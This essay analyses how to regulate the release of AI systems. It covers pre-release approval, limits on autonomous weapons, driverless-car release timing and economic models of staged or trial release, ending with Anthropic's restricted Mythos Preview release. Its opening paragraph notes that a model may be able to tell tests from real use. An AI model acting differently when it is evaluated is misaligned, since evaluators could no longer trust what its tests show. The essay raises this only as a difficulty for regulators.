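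Regulators' lack of knowledge is a greater problem here than for a refund cap or a freeway ban, because an official has to judge a general model's behaviour across uses that nobody can list, partly from tests that the model may be able to distinguish from real use. Approval could still work for narrower questions. Evaluators can measure fairly directly whether a model can break into a well-defended network, and the answer may be enough to justify limits on who can use it. They have a much weaker basis for certifying that a model with this ability will never use it.

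Evaluators inside a company could see information it might not submit, such as failed tests and changes between versions. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability doesn't require officials to predict which action will cause harm, and it gives the developer, who knows most about the model, a reason to look for problems. It works less well if the damages exceed what the developer could pay.

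A rule that applies at release also gives companies a reason to delay what they call a release. A developer could use a model internally for months, or give it to selected partners and call this testing. Requiring approval before public release might not have prevented the 2026 incidents. The SAFE AI Act could apply earlier, to tests and internal use. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until the middle of 2028.

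### Fixed limits on weapons

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The most detailed proposal for bounding such systems is the *Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in 2021. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a stored profile, such as the shape and heat of a tank, so the person who activated it does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

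The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon that kept learning after launch would have difficulty passing that test. The ICRC also wants to ban those designed or used to attack people. For the remaining weapons, it proposes several kinds of limit:

- **Target:** for example, only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and missile launchers.
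- **Duration, area and scale:** tight enough for a person to exercise judgement and control over the specific attack.
- **Situation:** for example, only places where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- **Supervision:** a person must be able to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

The limits on time and area reduce risk even when nobody knows how often the weapon makes mistakes. Suppose civilian vehicles enter an area at a rate of λ per square kilometre per hour, and the weapon mistakes a share q of them for tanks. The expected number of mistakes over an area A and a time t is λAtq, as long as the weapon has enough ammunition. With two vehicles per square kilometre per hour and one mistake per 1,000 vehicles, a weapon searching 100 square kilometres for six hours would make 1.2 mistakes on average. The average would fall to 0.01 if the weapon were limited to 10 square kilometres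 and half an hour.

That is a 120-fold reduction, and the factor would be the same if the true error rate were ten times higher. A limit on scale caps the number of wrong attacks, since a weapon that can fire only once can make only one. A commander can enforce these limits with a map, a clock and a count of munitions, so they are a good answer to the knowledge objection. The limit on targets is weaker because it relies on the weapon to recognise a tank. An enemy can also disguise a tank or park it near a school.

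Armies could also relabel a weapon by calling it defensive or claiming that a person supervises it. The label would not change how far the weapon can fly or how long it stays active, and inspectors could in principle check both from its design. Checking how an army uses the weapon in a war is much harder. A software change can also remove a limit on the weapon's operating area in minutes, whereas a small fuel tank is harder to change secretly.

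States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The General Assembly supported further talks in December 2024, by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions, but its resolutions do not bind states. The expert group in Geneva had a mandate to draft elements of an instrument and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Even if the group agreed on those elements, governments would still have to negotiate and ratify a treaty, so the ICRC's limits remain proposals.

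## Weighing the benefits of release against the value of waiting

Holding back a learning agent leads to avoidable deaths if the agent would have been safer than whatever people use in the meantime. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND, estimates the number of such deaths for driverless cars. It compares putting the cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average American driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

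RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios:

| | Early release | Late release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the first scenario, the cars improve as they drive and are about 90% safer than today's drivers by 2035. In the second, none go on sale until 2040. Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths, even though the later cars are adopted faster.

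Kalra and Groves modelled 500 such futures. Early release saved more lives in the long term in all of them, and in the short term in most. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that early release could save thousands more lives than the stricter policies within 15 years, and hundreds of thousands more within 30.

The agreement between the futures is unsurprising, because a car that is safer than human drivers will nearly always save lives. The size of the gain depends on what the user enters for how fast the cars spread and improve, and how ordinary cars and the amount people travel change. Kalra and Groves (2017) state in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model does not predict any of these. Kalra's spouse ran a company developing driverless vehicles at the time. RAND disclosed this and said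 he had no influence on the work.

A rough calculation shows why early learning matters. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If driverless cars drove 1% of the miles and were 10% safer than human drivers, they would save about 37 lives a year. If they drove 80% of the miles and were 90% safer, they would save about 26,600. Nearly all the benefit comes from the mature fleet. If the early cars were instead 10% more dangerous than human drivers, they would cause about 37 more deaths in a year at 1% of the miles. That year of driving would make up for those deaths if it brought the mature fleet forward by half a day.

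The same arithmetic can favour caution. If a bad crash turned the public against the technology and delayed the mature fleet by a year, 26,600 more people would die. Kalra warned that a backlash could halt the industry, and thought the right policy probably lay between releasing cars that are barely better than average and waiting for near perfection. Regulators would also struggle to apply a 10% rule, since such comparisons need billions of test miles, according to Kalra and Paddock.

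### Harms that appear only in use

Developers also argue that they can find some harms only by releasing a system. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes a 2025 interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that AI carries serious risks but said the only way to address them was to "ship product and learn".

There is some evidence that field use reveals problems that don't appear in testing. Microsoft's user studies missed a weakness in Tay that the public found within a day, and Waymo's trouble with closed lanes became apparent only in service. In a draft paper, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans argues more generally that a laboratory can find a system's direct effects but not what happens once everybody has adjusted to it. For example, an AI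 tutor may help each pupil in a trial, but pupils may lose motivation once teachers can no longer tell who wrote an essay. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change people's behaviour over several years.

"Only" is too strong, though, because testers can measure whether an unreleased model can break into a company's network, and they did so repeatedly in 2026. Altman's company also earns money by releasing models. His argument is most convincing for harms that depend on how large numbers of people respond. It supports some release of systems that pose such harms, but doesn't show how much is justified.

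### Waiting while beliefs improve

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model the case for waiting. An economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses. If it does, society learns of them at an unknown date, and some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

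Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so. Each year without one is mildly reassuring, so μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). Let r be the quality of the old technology divided by that of the new one, D the yearly damage in a sector after a disaster as a multiple of its output, and η the chance that the sector is stuck. When the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch if

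1 − r > μλη × [r/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)/(ρ − g_N)]

The left-hand side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and leaves the sector stuck. The bracket is the loss in that case, which is the old technology's future output plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output. The interest rate ρ discounts both, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies. Sectors with a larger D have more to lose, so they should wait longer.

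In their example, the initial probability of disaster is 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. A disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, half the sectors would be stuck, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The interest rate is 4% and the old technology grows at 2% a year. Putting these values into the condition gives the following shares of sectors that should have switched:

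| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is coming | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

The faster-growing technology should spread more slowly after the first few decades. Faster growth makes a future disaster more damaging, and it also makes the distant future so valuable that a delay of a few years matters little. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth is instead a reason to switch sooner in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output.

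These timetables are illustrations, not forecasts. Part of the delay comes from assuming that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so the first sectors to switch would gain almost nothing. The results are also very sensitive to η, the share of sectors stuck after a disaster. If that share were one in 20 instead of one in two, the last sector should switch after about 15 years in the slower-growth case, instead of a little over 40. A bound that made release easier to reverse could therefore justify a much earlier release.

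Unregulated companies switch to a new technology too soon because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may also switch in the wrong order. A social media company might profit from AI that spreads disinformation, so it would be among the first to use the technology even if the damage to democracy were among the worst. Taxing every sector equally would delay all of them but leave the order unchanged. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that regulators can improve on an unregulated market by letting low-damage sectors choose freely and barring the others until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although it is closer to a temporary ban on risky uses than to the supervised trials that the EU's AI Act provides for. This policy requires the regulator to know roughly which sectors could do the most damage.

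The whole argument depends on the simplifying assumption that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. The justification given is that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. But if nobody adopts it, there may be little to observe, and 20 years without observed harm would then be poor evidence of safety.

### Learning by releasing

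Gans changes this assumption. In his model, a regulator chooses the scale of release x in a first period, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). If the system is harmful, the regulator discovers this by the end of the period with probability x. Releasing the system to half the population thus has a 50% chance of exposing the harm, and not releasing it teaches nothing. If no harm appears, the regulator's estimate of the probability of harm falls from μ to

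μ(1 − x)/(1 − μx)

Gans calls this learning by doing. He contrasts it with lab learning, which Acemoglu and Lensman assume, where the chance of discovering harm does not depend on x. The table shows how he finds each kind of learning changes the best scale of release in the first period, compared with no learning. An optimist is someone who thinks harm is unlikely enough that release is worthwhile even without learning.

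| | Release can be reversed | Release cannot be reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning by doing | Release more | Optimists release less, pessimists may release more |
| Lab learning | No change | Optimists release less or the same, pessimists do not change |

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the work, says that real-world learning turns the precautionary argument "on its head". That is right when release is reversible, but if it can't be undone, even an optimist has a reason to hold back part of the release when learning happens by doing.

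### A shop's decision, worked through

Suppose the refund agent saves the shop $10,000 a year, but a serious hidden fault would cause $100,000 of damage a year. In units of $10,000, the benefit b is 1 and the damage d is 10. The shop plans for two years and multiplies second-year amounts by a discount factor δ of 0.9. If it could learn nothing, it would release the agent only if b were greater than μd, which means the probability μ of a fault would have to be below 10%.

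Now suppose that the shop can switch the agent off. If it releases the agent to everybody, it expects to gain b − μd in the first year and knows by the end whether there is a fault. It then keeps a sound agent, which happens with probability 1 − μ, and drops a faulty one. Releasing the agent pays if

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b ≥ 0, or μ ≤ (1 + δ)b/(d + δb) = 1.9/10.9 ≈ 17%

With a 15% chance of a fault, the shop should expect to lose $5,000 in the first year. But it also has an 85% chance of keeping a good agent in the second year, and that chance is worth $7,650 today, so the expected net gain is $2,650. A smaller release is never better here, because the total payoff is linear in x once the release is large enough to affect the later decision.

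Release is much harder to reverse if the shop closes its returns department as it moves customers to the agent, and cannot rehire the staff. Say it moves a share x of its customers in the first year. If a fault appears, those customers stay with a faulty agent while the rest stay with human staff. If none appears, the shop moves everybody. The total expected payoff is

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x)

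The first term is what the shop would expect if it moved everybody in the second year whatever happened. The second is the value of finding a fault in time. It contains x because a larger release is more likely to expose a fault, and 1 − x because the discovery protects only customers who have not yet moved. To find the best x, set the derivative to zero:

x = 1/2 + (b − μd)/(2δμ(d − b))

With the shop's numbers, x reaches 1 when μ falls to 1/18.1, or about 5.5%. The shop should move all its customers at once if μ is below that, and only some of them if μ is between that and about 11.8%. At 11.8%, even the best partial release has an expected payoff of zero, and above that the shop should keep its staff.

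| Probability of a fault | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | Everybody | Everybody | Everybody |
| 8% | Everybody | Everybody | 65% of customers |
| 11% | Nobody | Everybody | 44% of customers |
| 15% | Nobody | Everybody | Nobody |
| 20% | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The best partial release never shrinks to a handful of customers. Just below 11.8%, it covers about 41% of customers, because in this model a small release is unlikely to expose the fault. That assumption is questionable for software, where a few hundred customers are often enough to reveal a common error.

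These limits follow from the payoffs in Gans's 2024 draft, but the draft states some of the limits incorrectly. In the reversible case, it has d − δb where it should have d + δb, which would give 21% instead of 17%. Its upper limit for partial release works out at 14% instead of 11.8%. These errors do not affect his broader argument. The published version, Gans (2025), *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, also concludes that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption can be reversed.

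The shop can use the same numbers to decide whether to wait for laboratory tests. Suppose the probability of a fault is 8%, release is irreversible, and a year of testing would catch a fault with probability c. If the shop waits and then releases the agent unless the tests find a fault, its expected payoff is 0.18 + 0.648c. The best partial release without testing is worth 0.457. Ignoring the cost of testing, waiting is therefore better if the tests would catch more than about 43% of serious faults. A shop could reasonably expect tests to catch that share of misread delivery dates, but not of frauds that customers have yet to invent. It could also test and release at the same time, which Gans's comparison leaves out.

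Capping refunds changes the decision by lowering d. If a cap halved the damage to $50,000 a year, a reversible release would be worthwhile up to a 32% chance of a fault. An irreversible release to everybody would be best up to 11.6%, about twice the previous limit. The shop would also gain less from discovering a fault, because the fault would do less damage. Gans concludes that, when learning comes from use, reducing harm partly substitutes for learning about it.

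People can also invest in reversibility. In a commentary, Gans (2024) called for institutional and infrastructure reforms to make AI adoption more reversible. The shop could pay to keep three of its returns staff and have them settle a share of the claims, so that they stay in practice and can take over if the shop turns the agent off.

### Trial first, then approval

Unlike the shop in this example, which bears the damage itself, a developer usually bears only part of it and may also think harm is less likely than the public does. Guerreiro and colleagues show that when these two problems occur together, the usual economic remedy, a tax equal to the harm, fails.

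If developers have to pay after harm occurs, optimistic ones expect to pay little and release too much. If the regulator instead taxes them in advance, it has to adjust the tax for their beliefs, which it cannot observe. Developers would pretend to be worried if that lowered their tax.

One proposed solution has two stages. The regulator first decides whether to allow full release or only a trial with a limited number of users. After the trial, it either approves general release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because it controls the number of users directly.

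The model also gives the best size for the trial. Suppose κ users are certain to produce useful information, and a smaller number m does so with probability (m/κ)^a, where a is between 0 and 1. Let N be the whole population and Λ the expected future gain per person from having the information, divided by the expected net cost of letting one more person into the trial. The best trial has

m = κ × (aΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − a))

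users, up to a maximum of κ. For example, take a population of one million, κ = 10,000 and a = 0.5. If Λ is 0.01, the trial should have 2,500 users and a 50% chance of producing information. If Λ is half as large, it should have only 625 users and a 25% chance. A regulator that counts all the harm to outsiders will choose a smaller trial than a developer that counts only its own share.

Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which later decisions no longer matter, so the regulator permits systems whose expected benefit exceeds their expected harm and forbids the rest, without a trial. Gans gets a different answer because in his model only the released share is irreversible. The first assumption can be right for a model with published weights, since once 1,000 people have downloaded them, the developer may be unable to stop others from getting a copy. Gans's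 assumption can be right for an agent that handles shop refunds. Even if 1,000 shops give it lasting control, other shops can still learn from those shops' mistakes and refuse.

The policy is best when judged by the regulator's beliefs, so a regulator that greatly overestimates the danger will hold back useful systems. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that making developers pay for harm can work well when developers know much more about the risks than regulators do, the two sides largely agree about those risks, and courts can enforce the payments.

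### A hard limit when the developer knows more

A regulator may not know what a developer is learning. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) looks for the rule that does best in the worst case over what the developer might learn and when. It assumes that development cannot be undone and that, given the same beliefs, the developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator.

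One proposal is to charge the developer a fixed fee at the start and nothing more up to a set level of development or deployment, with a hard quota at that level. Below the quota, the developer is free to respond to what it learns. If it becomes worried enough to stop, the regulator, which is more cautious, would want it to stop too. A tax on each further step could make the developer stop when continuing would have been better for everyone.

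The quota protects against a developer that is slightly optimistic. Suppose that each unit of development earns the developer 1 if the technology is beneficial and costs it 1 if it is harmful. If the technology is harmful, the public also loses 0.1 × l², where l is the total amount of development. A developer that is 51% sure the technology is beneficial expects to gain 0.02 from every unit, so it will keep going as long as it can. After l units, the regulator's expected payoff at the same level of confidence is

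0.02l − 0.049l²

After 10 units of development, the developer expects a net gain of 0.2, while the regulator expects a net loss of 4.7. After 100 units, the regulator's expected loss is 488. They agree about the evidence, but the developer doesn't count the damage that grows with the square of development.

Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a regulator without a quota does worst when the absence of bad news keeps the developer just confident enough to continue. This could easily happen with a technology whose harms are rare and extreme, because every month without an incident seems to justify the next step. A constant tax per unit does not prevent this outcome, but a tax that rises steeply enough can.

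If the regulator is also learning, the quota should change with the regulator's own evidence, not the developer's confidence. A regulator with no staff able to assess an AI model would have to leave the quota unchanged. This protects the public from a developer's wishful thinking, but it also holds back a developer that has good private evidence of safety. Koh and Sanguanmoo accept this drawback because, in the worst case, no tax-based rule can distinguish a developer with strong evidence from one that is only slightly optimistic.

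### What a limited release can reveal

In these models, evidence from a limited release counts as evidence about the system as a whole, but such a release can reveal only harms that can happen within its limits.

Suppose the shop thinks there is an 11% chance of a serious fault, and that half of this comes from organised fraud, which nobody will attempt while refunds are capped at $20. A long trial under the cap would expose every other kind of fault. If it finds none, the probability of a fault falls to

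0.055/(1 − 0.055) ≈ 5.8%

The probability of harm will stay the same however long the trial runs, because the fraudsters are waiting for larger refunds. In Gans's formula, it would fall to zero only if the trial were certain to expose any harm and found none. The shop should treat a clean trial at $20 as grounds for trying $40, and watch for fraud after the increase.

Some harms also depend on scale. One customer who finds a trick costs the shop a refund, but 10,000 customers who share it online can use up the daily limit every morning. A trial with 500 people who don't know each other could run for years without this happening.

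Learning by doing is a good argument for release only when someone is looking for the harm, because harm can go unnoticed. In Gans's model, full release always exposes a harmful system, but one of Anthropic's security incidents went undetected from January until August 2026. If the shop noticed only half of serious faults, the highest fault probability at which a reversible release pays would drop from 17% to 12.7%. At a 15% chance of a fault, the expected gain of $2,650 would become a loss of $3,425.

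The models also add up gains and losses mostly without tracking who receives them. In the RAND scenarios, early release saves many more people than it harms, but the people harmed are mostly not the people saved, and a pedestrian hit by an early car has not agreed to the trade-off. Learning through release is easier to accept when the people at risk have chosen to take that risk, or when a bound keeps the worst outcome small enough that they can be compensated for it.

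### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. The organisations were to use it to secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

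Guerreiro and colleagues cite Glasswing as an example of the kind of trial their model predicts. They say that when they first presented their work, people often thought it implausible that companies would deliberately hold back a product to learn about its risks. But Anthropic chose the size of the Glasswing trial and decided when to go further, whereas in their model a regulator makes both decisions because developers tend to be too optimistic.

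The restricted release could have shown how well the model found flaws and how often it made mistakes when competent defenders used it. It was a much poorer test of misuse, because organisations chosen to protect software have little reason to attack it. The general release also involved a different model with extra safeguards, so Anthropic could not assume that two months of experience with Mythos Preview would carry over.

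The delay also had a benefit that didn't depend on learning about the model. Attackers could not use Fable 5 to exploit the flaws that the partners had repaired before June. In Gans's terms, waiting could reduce the damage d as well as the uncertainty about it. That makes a short delay more attractive than his comparison suggests, if defenders use the time to repair flaws.

Anthropic can withdraw access to a model on its own servers, but it cannot undo a break-in carried out with the model. The risk of such irreversible damage is the main reason to start with a few trusted users when releasing a model that can hack.
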